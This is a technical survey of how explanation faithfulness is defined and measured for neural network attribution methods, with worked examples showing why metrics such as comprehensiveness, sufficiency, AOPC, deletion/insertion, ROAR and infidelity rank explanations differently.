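# Formal definitions of explanation faithfulness and why their metrics disagree

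## What an explanation claims and what faithfulness means

A neural network computes its output through a very long chain of arithmetic, and people cannot tell from the arithmetic why it made a decision. Explanation methods give them something shorter, such as a list of the words that mattered most to the result. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately represents the model. Because an unfaithful explanation can still look sensible, researchers have developed formal metrics that score explanations for faithfulness. These metrics often rank the same explanations differently.

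A small case shows why anyone wants such a test. Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, which presents a software library for comparing explanation methods, ran a sentiment classifier on the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" The classifier gave the label "positive" a probability of 0.92. They then applied several explanation methods to that output. Two of them, SHAP and LIME (both described below), produced these numbers, where a positive number means that the word pushed towards "positive":

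| Word | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | −0.07 |
| movie | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| a | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| great | 0.35 | −0.24 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.06 |

If SHAP is right, the two occurrences of "great" drove the classification and the classifier missed the joke. If LIME is right, both occurrences counted against the positive label, and "nap" contributed more to it than any other word. A developer would fix the classifier differently in each case. Attanasio and colleagues favored SHAP because all three faithfulness metrics in their library scored it above LIME. But one of those metrics scored a version of another method, integrated gradients, above SHAP, while the other two ranked that version at or near the bottom. SHAP and LIME still disagree in newer work, such as *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), where the feature LIME ranked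 first in credit-risk models came eleventh under SHAP.

### Scores, attributions, rationales and circuits

The definitions all start from the model score s(x). For a classifier, this is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on input x, or the logit, the raw value from which the network computes that probability. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) specifies that the class stays fixed when the input is changed. If the model classifies a changed version of the film sentence as "negative", s is still the probability of "positive".

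An attribution is a list of numbers φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d), one per input feature, meant to give each feature's contribution to s(x). Each column of numbers in the table above is an attribution. A rationale is a set of features, without numbers, identified as the basis for the prediction. Some methods output a rationale directly, but more often people make one from an attribution by keeping the k features with the highest numbers. With k = 2, SHAP's rationale for the film sentence is the two occurrences of "great", and LIME's is "nap" and the exclamation mark.

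Circuits are a different kind of explanation because they describe the inside of the network. A circuit is a subset of the network's internal components and connections that is proposed to carry out a given task. Researchers usually test this by ablation, which means replacing a component's signal with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input, and observing the output. If the output hardly changes, the task probably did not depend on that component, unless another part of the network compensated for the change.

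### How the attribution methods compute their numbers

Gradient saliency is the oldest of the methods that later sections compare. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score, so they took the absolute value of the score's derivative with respect to each pixel. A large value means that the score is very sensitive to tiny changes in that pixel.

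Gradient times input multiplies the derivative for each feature by that feature's value. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar et al., 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate assumes the slope at x stays constant, so it is inaccurate wherever the model curves.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example of this failure. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so both gradient methods give x no credit for an output that x alone produced. Their remedy, integrated gradients, picks a reference input x′ and collects the derivatives all along the straight line from x′ to x:

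$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with x′ = 0, this gives x the full credit of 1. In general, the attributions sum to s(x) − s(x′).

Occlusion needs no derivatives. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, that probability fell sharply, and if a ball stayed visible, the model predicted "tennis ball". The drop at each position is the attribution for the covered patch.

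*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which generates many versions of the input with random features switched off and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the resulting scores, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original. A width parameter σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance from the original. The formula's coefficients are the attributions.

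Shapley-value methods borrow a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Add the features to the input one at a time, note how much the score changes when feature i arrives, and average that change over every possible order of arrival. Written over sets S of features already present, out of the full set F, this is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F| - |S| - 1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

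where v(S) is the score when only the features in S are known. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defines v(S) as the expected model output given those features. Lundberg and Lee also proved that LIME's regression returns the Shapley values under one particular choice of weights, loss and penalty. LIME's standard choices are different ones, so nothing guarantees that the two methods agree.

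Most of these methods have to "remove" features, but most networks have no setting for a missing feature, so the methods substitute a replacement called the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for vision models and a zero vector for text. Zeiler and Fergus used grey, and Lundberg and Lee average over other values that the feature could take. With any baseline, the changed input may be out of distribution, that is, unlike anything in the training data. If a grey square covers part of a photograph, the score may drop because the image is now unusual, whether or not the model normally relies on what the square covers. Ablating a component inside the network has the same weakness, since zero may be a value that the component never outputs in ordinary use.

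### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They argue that treating people's preference for an explanation as evidence of its quality confuses the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge has no cue to distrust it.

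An explanation can help people do their work without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model used. A user study of this system would correctly show that it is useful but would not measure faithfulness.

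In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) reviewed the field's mathematical definitions and found papers using the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. For example, "fidelity" usually means faithfulness, but some papers use it for stability under small changes of the input.

### Why there is no answer key

Explanations of a real network can't be checked against the model's true reasons, because nobody has a list of them. Finding them was the purpose of the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people can't grade explanations either, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human annotations of the "right" evidence don't solve the problem, because they record what a model *should* use. Sundararajan and colleagues mention boxes that people draw around the object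 in a photograph. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, their method also highlighted the leaf under the insect, and the model may well have used the leaf. An attribution that stayed inside the box would have matched the annotation better, but it could have been a less accurate account of what the model used.

This leaves indirect tests, in which one changes something and checks whether the model responds as the explanation implies. A bad result could come from artefacts of the changed data, a fault in the model or a fault in the attribution method, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of distinguished between these causes. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), a controlled comparison of SHAP and LIME, concludes that users likewise have no way to tell whether a difference between two explanations is meaningful or an artefact.

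Understanding a model completely doesn't always settle which explanation of it is correct. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), where the output is 1. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller value all along the path from baseline to input. The Shapley rule gives each variable ½, because whichever variable is added second raises the output. Occlusion, applied to the same function, gives each variable 1, since setting either to zero reduces the output to zero. All three computations are correct, but they measure different things, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the first two "somewhat subjective".

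Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is shorter than the model, so it loses information and will deviate from the model's behavior on some inputs. Critics can therefore always find a counterexample, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider a literature built on such refutations unproductive. Ribeiro and colleagues had already acknowledged for LIME that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, so they settled for accuracy near a single input. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or faithful in one region of inputs but not in another. This seems right, but measuring degrees of faithfulness requires a scale, and choosing one requires deciding what the explanation claims.

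### One attribution, several claims

Shanklin and colleagues point out that attributions and rationales do not specify what they claim. One reader can take the SHAP column in the opening table as a prediction of how far the score would move if each word changed, another can take it as a ranking of the words by importance, and a third may only want the set of top words. The column can be accurate under one of these readings and inaccurate under another. Multiplying every number in it by ten would leave the ranking and the top words unchanged, but the numbers would then add up to 9.8, which is too large to account for a probability that cannot exceed 1. Conversely, an error of 0.02 would barely affect the predictions but could reverse the order of "a" and "for", which have SHAP values of 0.06 and 0.05.

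Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about what counts as a disagreement between two explanations. Of these, 21 counted a different set of top features, 19 a different sign, and 18 a different order among the top features. Twenty-four said that values from different methods were not directly comparable. So a metric that checks whether the values predict changes in the score measures something that these practitioners mostly set aside when they compared explanations.

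To compare two orderings, researchers use rank correlation. Take four words from the film sentence: "movie", "for", the second "great" and "nap". From highest value to lowest, SHAP's order is great, movie, for, nap. LIME's is nap, for, movie, great. Spearman's coefficient works from the gap d between the two positions of each of the n items:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The gaps are 3 for "great", 1 for "movie", 1 for "for" and 3 for "nap". Their squares sum to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/60 = −1, which is a perfect reversal. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated ones give values near 0. But Krishna and colleagues note that people usually pick top features by magnitude and ignore the sign. Ordered by magnitude, LIME's list becomes great, nap, movie, for, while SHAP's stays the same. The squared gaps now sum to 6, and ρ = 0.4. The same eight numbers give a perfect reversal or moderate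 agreement, depending on whether a negative score is treated as low importance or as strong importance in the other direction.

Another common coefficient, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs that both lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the magnitude orderings, four of the six pairs agree and two do not, so τ = 0.33. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reports that SHAP and LIME shared 80% of their top ten features on credit-risk data, but τ was only 0.43 (p = 0.18), so the agreement in order could be due to chance. A lender could call the two methods consistent if it needs only the group of important features, but not if it has to state the most important reason.

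Rationales are also ambiguous. Singling out a set of features may mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), the output depends on x₁, since setting x₁ to zero changes it from 1 to 0. But x₁ alone is not enough, since setting x₂ to zero also changes the output to 0. For max(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 1), either feature alone is enough to keep the output at 1, so the output does not depend on either one individually.

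## Tests that remove or restore features

The two readings of a rationale, that the prediction needs it or that it is enough, call for separate tests. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined both tests for a benchmark of seven text datasets. Let R be the rationale, x∖R the text without the words in R, and x^R the text reduced to those words alone:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = s(x) - s(x \setminus R) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

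Comprehensiveness is how much the model's score for the predicted class falls when the rationale is deleted, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is how much the score falls when everything except the rationale is deleted, so a low value is good. Negative comprehensiveness means that deleting the rationale made the predicted class more probable, which counts against the rationale. Negative sufficiency means that the class was more probable given the rationale alone than given the full text.

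To see how the two differ, suppose one classifier labels a review positive if it contains "superb" or "wonderful", and a second does so only if it contains both. Each gives a score of 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The review being explained contains both words and "plot", which neither classifier uses.

| Rationale | Either word: comprehensiveness | Either word: sufficiency | Both words: comprehensiveness | Both words: sufficiency |
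|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| superb, wonderful | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| plot | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For the either-word classifier, deleting "superb" doesn't change the output because "wonderful" remains, and keeping only "superb" doesn't change it either. The rationale "superb" therefore gets the worst comprehensiveness in the table and perfect sufficiency. For the both-words classifier, it gets the reverse. Both scores are correct for the first classifier because "superb" is enough to produce its output, but the output doesn't depend on that word.

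Each score can also fail to distinguish a word the model uses from one it ignores. On the either-word classifier, comprehensiveness is zero for both "superb", which the model uses, and "plot", which it ignores. On the both-words classifier, sufficiency gives the two words the same score. Requiring good values on both scores picks out the pair, but it would also accept the entire review as a rationale, since deleting all the text destroys the prediction and keeping it all preserves it. So a comparison only makes sense between rationales of similar length. To turn an attribution into a rationale, DeYoung and colleagues took as many top-ranked words as human annotators had marked on average in that dataset.

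They also tried a version that averages over several lengths, described below. In 2019 they used it to compare simple gradients, LIME and attention weights (numbers a network computes to set how much each word feeds into later layers). Gradients had better comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets, while attention had better sufficiency on five. The gaps on those five were only 0.009 to 0.015, which is weak evidence that the ranking really reverses. LIME came first on both scores on six of the seven datasets, so the two tests can agree when one method is clearly ahead.

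### Scoring a whole ranking

Cutting a ranking at one length throws most of it away. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, had already found a way round this for images. They divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, rank the squares by attribution, and overwrite them one at a time with random values, starting from the top. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and L is the number of steps, the area over the perturbation curve is

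$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[s(x) - s(x^{(k)})\big]$$

averaged over images. On a plot of the model score against the number of steps, an early fall leaves a large area above the curve, so high is good. Only the order of the squares enters the calculation, and the attribution values themselves drop out. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared about the order of the most relevant regions and not about the order of the irrelevant ones. They repeated the process ten times to even out the random values.

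DeYoung and colleagues adapted this to text by averaging comprehensiveness and sufficiency separately over rationales made of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

In the 2015 experiments, which used 5,040 images from each of three collections, layer-wise relevance propagation had the highest AOPC values. This method passes the output score back through the network layer by layer while keeping its total constant. Samek and colleagues also applied gradient saliency to a classifier trained on MIT Places, a collection of scene photographs. On test images from that collection, gradient saliency at first did clearly better than a random order. With the same classifier, it did worse than random on images from a different collection, SUN397. Samek and colleagues suggest that the gradients were describing the classifier in a region of inputs where training had not shaped it properly. A method's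 AOPC value therefore depends on the model and the data as well as the method, a problem that later work measured directly.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed a pair of curves that cover the whole image. The deletion test works as follows:

1. Record the model score on the original image.
2. Set the next N highest-ranked pixels to zero and record the score again.
3. Repeat until no non-zero pixels remain.
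4. Plot the scores against the fraction of pixels removed and take the area under the curve.

A low area is good because the score should fall sharply early on. If deletion and AOPC removed the same features in the same way and used the same step weights, AOPC would equal s(x) minus the deletion score, and the two tests would rank explanations of a given output identically. In practice, they use different replacement values and cover different amounts of the image.

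The insertion test starts with a blurred copy of the image, restores all the original pixels in order of importance, and again takes the area under the curve. Here a high area is good, because restoring a few well-chosen pixels should be enough to raise the model's score for the class.

Petsiuk and colleagues use a blurred canvas for insertion because a classifier may mistake an oval patch of restored pixels on a plain canvas for a balloon, and blurring avoids such sharp edges. They use zeros for deletion because blurring a small region barely removes anything, since a good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings. These choices are sensible, but they give the two scores different baselines, and the baseline can itself change the rankings.

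The deletion and insertion tests agreed in the 2018 paper that introduced them. That paper also introduced RISE, which runs the model on thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and gives each pixel the average score of the copies in which it stayed visible. With the ResNet50 image classifier, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion (lower is better) and 0.727 on insertion (higher is better), LIME scored 0.122 and 0.694, and a sliding occluding square scored 0.142 and 0.662. Both tests ranked the three methods in the same order, on this network and on a second one.

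In later papers, the deletion and insertion tests no longer agreed on which method was best. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) points out that the first few steps largely determine either score. In those steps, a deletion test uses images close to the original, while an insertion test uses images close to the baseline. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), an attribution map that spreads over the image does well on insertion because it restores useful secondary detail early, while a sharp map does well on deletion. This would explain why RISE leads on insertion and the paper's own method leads on deletion.

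Both papers prefer deletion, arguing that behaviour near the actual input matters more. This is fair if the explanation is supposed to describe the model near that input, but it is also convenient, since each paper's own method scored worse than RISE on insertion.

### Adding noise instead of removing features

The prediction gap on important features (PGI) and the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU), which Agarwal and colleagues introduced, disturb features without deleting them. Shanklin and colleagues write them as

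$$\mathrm{PGI}_k = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim q(\cdot \mid x,\, S_k)}\,\big|s(x) - s(x')\big| \qquad\qquad \mathrm{PGU}_k = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim q(\cdot \mid x,\, F \setminus S_k)}\,\big|s(x) - s(x')\big|$$

where S_k contains the k features with the highest attributions, F is the set of all features, and q is the perturbation distribution. For numerical features, q adds Gaussian noise to the features named after x and leaves the rest alone. Each formula averages over draws of the noise, and the reported score is the area under that average as k varies. A high PGI is good, since noise in the important features should move the score. A low PGU is good, since noise in the others should not.

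PGI resembles comprehensiveness, but it takes the absolute value of the change in score, which can change the verdict on an explanation. If disturbing a feature raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8, PGI counts a gap of 0.2 in the explanation's favour, whereas comprehensiveness would count the same change as −0.2 against it.

Second, noise usually leaves a feature near its original value. The earlier function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2, setting x to zero lowers the output by 1, so an explanation that selects x gets the best possible comprehensiveness. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would almost never push x below 1, so the same explanation would have a PGI of about zero.

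### Best and worst possible scores

Is a comprehensiveness of 0.3 good? It depends on how far the model score could have fallen. If the predicted class has probability 0.9 on the full text and 0.5 on an empty one, a fall of 0.3 is three quarters of the distance between them. If the empty text gives 0.1, the same fall is less than half. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, use an earlier correction by Carton and colleagues that divides by this distance:

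$$\frac{\max\big(0,\; s(x) - s(x \setminus R)\big)}{s(x) - s(x_0)}$$

where x₀ is the input with everything set to zero. They rescale sufficiency in a similar way. This takes care of models with different starting and finishing points, but not of everything that sets the range of an area score.

In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) use four small models to show what is missed by dividing scores by the difference between a model's output with all features and its output with none. Each model takes four features with values 0 or 1. All four output 1 when every feature is present and 0 when none is, so the division would not change their scores. They remove the features one at a time and average the fall in output over the four steps.

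| Model | Lowest possible area | Highest possible area |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The first two models are plain sums, so the correct attributions are the coefficients. Removing the first model's features from the largest coefficient down lowers its output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, which averages 0.75. The same procedure gives 0.90 for the second model, because most of its output comes from x₃, which is removed first. Both explanations are perfectly faithful, but the second scores higher because its model relies on fewer features.

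Interactions between features also shift the range. Removing one feature from a pair has no effect in the "or" model, however good the ranking, but has the full effect in the "and" model. The worst ordering for the "and" model scores 0.65, which is higher than the 0.60 scored by the best ordering for the "or" model. Comparing the two models by their raw areas would therefore make explanations of the "and" model seem more faithful, whatever the explanations were.

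Edin and colleagues compute sufficiency in the same framework by removing features from the least important upwards, so the lowest possible area is the best sufficiency and the highest is the best comprehensiveness. Their repair places each result within the range available for that model and input:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

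Finding the exact limits requires trying every ordering of the features. The longest inputs in their short-text datasets have 12 features, which gives about 479 million orderings. For longer texts they use beam search, which builds orderings one feature at a time and keeps only the best B partial orderings at each step. Setting B to 5 gave stable limits on four of the five long-text datasets, but the news dataset AG-News needed a B of 1,000, perhaps because some of its features matter only in combination.

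Edin and colleagues tested how much this matters for real networks by applying eight attribution methods to twelve public language models built on four architectures (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2). The texts came from three sentiment datasets, one news dataset and one dataset of sentence pairs. They removed a word by replacing it with the model's mask token, or with an end-of-text token for GPT-2, which has no mask token. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible area was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and around 0.8 for one BERT model. A raw score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

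They then used Kendall's τ to compare rankings before and after normalisation. When they ranked *models*, τ for sufficiency was 0.47 on longer Yelp reviews and 0.43 on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. For comprehensiveness, it ranged from 0.25 on AG-News to 0.93 on IMDB film reviews. Only the model ranking for sufficiency on the sentence pairs stayed the same. When they ranked *attribution methods* on the same model, τ was between 0.81 and 0.99.

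For a single model and input, normalising subtracts one constant and divides by another, so it cannot reorder the methods. It can reorder only their averages across inputs, by giving some inputs more weight than before. The comparison of gradients, LIME and attention in *ERASER* is therefore safer, because the model stayed the same. Comparisons across models are riskier but common. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compared raw areas across models, including several that claimed to have made models easier to explain. Their results may still be right, but the raw scores can't establish them.

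Some models still scored differently after normalisation. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model violates assumptions built into the attribution methods, such as independence between features, but they did not test this.

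A normalised comprehensiveness of 1 shows only that an ordering makes the model score fall fastest on average, and a search over removals can find that ordering without any insight into how the model works. Edin and colleagues mention the criticism that removal metrics are themselves attribution methods, so a high score may only show that two methods resemble each other. People can also optimise for the metric. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) makes insertion and deletion scores part of a model's training.

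### Removal with retraining, and without it

All of these scores come from running a trained model on incomplete inputs, which may be out of distribution. Zhao and Aletras doubt that a model processes a text with missing words the same way it processes the whole text.

They propose doing less damage to the input by keeping every word but setting a random part of its vector (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model) to zero. A word with an attribution of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 loses about 80% of its vector in the comprehensiveness test and keeps about 80% in the sufficiency test. Partial erasure can also distinguish two methods that select the same top two words in opposite order, whereas deleting both words gives the methods the same score.

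Hooker and colleagues took a more drastic approach in 2019 with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works on a whole dataset:

1. Compute attributions for every training and test input.
2. In each input, replace a fixed fraction of the highest-ranked features with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training data.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test data, and repeat the procedure for other fractions.

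A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better ranking, with a random ranking as the baseline. Because the new model was trained on altered inputs, they are no longer out of distribution for it, so lost accuracy is better evidence of lost information. The area scores in *ERASER* follow a similar idea, but DeYoung and colleagues reuse the existing model, whereas ROAR trains a new one for each fraction of features removed.

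The objection to ROAR is that it tests an explanation on a retrained model rather than the model being explained. Suppose a dataset contains two identical features, x₁ and x₂, and the original model uses only x₁. An attribution that gives all the credit to x₁ is correct. But if one removes x₁ everywhere and retrains, the new model learns to use x₂ and loses no accuracy, so ROAR rates the correct explanation as worthless. An explanation that named x₂, which the original model ignores, would get the same result. Deleting each feature from the original model's input without retraining distinguishes the two explanations, because the output changes only when x₁ is removed. ROAR therefore measures how much the removed features help a learner predict the label beyond what the remaining features allow. This is useful for choosing which data to collect, but it can differ from how much a particular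 trained model relies on those features.

A model retrained on images with pixels removed can also learn from the shape of the removed region. If an attribution marks exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the new model can learn to recognise birds from these holes. Its accuracy then stays high even though the attribution found the right pixels.

Rong and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with ROAD, "remove and debias". It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the outline of the gap hard to detect. ROAD then measures the original model's accuracy on the filled-in images without retraining, so it tests the same model that the explanation describes. It also needs much less computation than ROAR, which requires a new training run for every explanation method and every fraction of pixels removed.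 But the filling relies on nearby pixels being good predictors of one another, so it does not transfer directly to tables or text. The columns of a loan application have no comparable neighbours, and averaging the words on either side of a gap does not produce a word.

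## Tests that check whether attribution values predict the model's response

Most removal tests use an attribution only to select or rank features, so they don't check its values. SHAP gave the word "movie" in the film sentence a value of 0.12. Any value between 0.06 and 0.35 would have given the word the same rank and the same test results. But if 0.12 is an amount, deleting "movie" should lower the model's score by about 0.12, and deleting "movie" together with one "great" should lower it by about 0.47. Running the model on the shortened sentences would test both predictions.

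### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a metric for this purpose, which they call infidelity. Draw a random change I from a perturbation distribution μ, subtract it from the input, and compare the fall in the score with the fall that the attribution predicts. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the two:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

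The product φᵀI is the sum of φᵢIᵢ over all features. Lower values of the metric are better, and zero means that the attribution predicted every change exactly. Each φᵢ is a rate, the change in the model's score per unit of feature i. Multiplying this rate by the difference between the feature and its baseline gives a contribution like those in the SHAP column. If the feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, the rate and the contribution are the same number.

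For a given input and perturbation distribution, infidelity is a quadratic function of φ, so setting its derivative to zero gives the best possible attribution. Writing Δ(I) for the observed fall s(x) − s(x − I),

$$\mathbb{E}[I I^{\top}]\,\phi^* = \mathbb{E}[I\,\Delta(I)] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \phi^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[I I^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[I\,\Delta(I)]$$

This is an ordinary least squares regression of the score changes on the perturbations, with no intercept. The solution is unique if the matrix has an inverse, which requires perturbations that vary in every direction. Yeh and colleagues can write the same solution as a weighted average of integrated gradients because integrated gradients along the line from x − I to x reproduce Δ(I) exactly.

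They also show that several familiar methods solve this regression for particular perturbations. The last three rows of this table refer to contributions, after multiplication by the distance from the baseline.

| Perturbation | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| One feature changes by a vanishingly small amount | Gradient |
| One feature goes to zero | Occlusion |
| A random subset goes to zero, with Shapley weights on the subsets | Shapley values |
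| All features go to the baseline together | Any attribution with the right total |

A method ranks first when the test perturbs inputs the same way the method does. In 2019, Yeh and colleagues confirmed this for SHAP, which had the lowest infidelity when they drew the perturbations from SHAP's own distribution.

### A model with an interaction

The score s(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ is 4 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Removing x₁ lowers the score by 3, removing x₂ lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 4. The two separate drops add up to 5 because each includes the loss of the interaction term x₁x₂.

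The gradient and occlusion both give the attribution (3, 2). Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give (2.5, 1.5), splitting the interaction evenly. If the three removals are equally likely, the least-squares equations are 2φ₁ + φ₂ = 7 and φ₁ + 2φ₂ = 6, with the solution (2.67, 1.67). The infidelity of each attribution depends on which removals the test includes:

| Attribution | One feature at a time | Both together | All three removals |
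|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| (2.5, 1.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| (2.67, 1.67) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

No attribution can reach zero in the last column, because that would require φ₁ = 3, φ₂ = 2 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 4. The first two attributions also swap places between the first two columns, although the metric, the model and the input stay the same.

In the 2019 paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the perturbations removed random squares from the image. Infidelity was 15.99 for gradient times input, 16.03 for integrated gradients and 5.78 for SHAP. The least-squares attribution for square removal had the lowest infidelity, 2.27, but it had been fitted to this test.

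A user study from the same paper is more informative. Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on pictures of birds and frogs with a caption alongside. One classifier relied only on the picture and the other only on the caption, and 16 people used explanations to judge which was which. They were right 88% of the time with the least-squares attribution, 47% with gradients, 50% with smoothed gradients and 53% with integrated gradients, where guessing would give 50%. But the perturbations behind the least-squares attribution removed exactly the left or right half of the image, so they matched the question that people had to answer. Each method also received only 32 judgements, so the scores of the other three were spaced one judgement apart, even though their infidelity ranged from 0.35 to 0.55. The study supports fitting an attribution to a known question, but it is weak evidence that lower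 infidelity makes an explanation more informative in general.

### Correlation instead of squared error

Infidelity builds on an earlier idea. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) defined a property called sensitivity-n. An attribution has it if, for every set S of n features,

$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = s(x) - s(x_{S \to 0})$$

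where the last term is the score with the features in S set to zero. Occlusion satisfies sensitivity-1 by construction. In the two-feature model, sensitivity-1 requires (3, 2) and sensitivity-2 requires a total of 4, so no attribution has both. Ancona and colleagues proved that the five methods they compared satisfy the property for every n only when the model behaves linearly. Their explanation is that one number per feature leaves too little freedom to describe interactions. With ten features, ten numbers would have to match 1,023 different subsets.

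One solution is to score groups of features, as *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) does. In the two-feature model, scores of 2 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and 1 for the pair exactly predict the model's response to all three removals. But ten features form 1,023 possible groups, so a short explanation has to leave most of them out.

Since exact agreement is usually impossible, Ancona and colleagues measured how closely each method's attributions tracked the score changes. For each n, they drew 100 random subsets of n features, computed the Pearson correlation between the summed attributions and the score changes, and averaged it over a thousand inputs. In these 2017 experiments, occlusion did best on very small subsets, but its correlation fell as the subsets grew. Integrated gradients kept a higher correlation on large subsets. All the methods did almost equally well on a shallow network for film reviews, which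 had learned to treat each word nearly independently of the others.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, turned the correlation into a single score, now usually called faithfulness correlation:

$$\mu_F(\phi) = \operatorname*{corr}_{S:\,|S| = n}\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; s(x) - s(x_{S \to x'})\Big)$$

The user fixes one subset size n and a baseline x′. Scores range from −1 to 1, and higher is better. Bhatt and colleagues also sample the subsets and acknowledge that the resulting estimate may be inaccurate.

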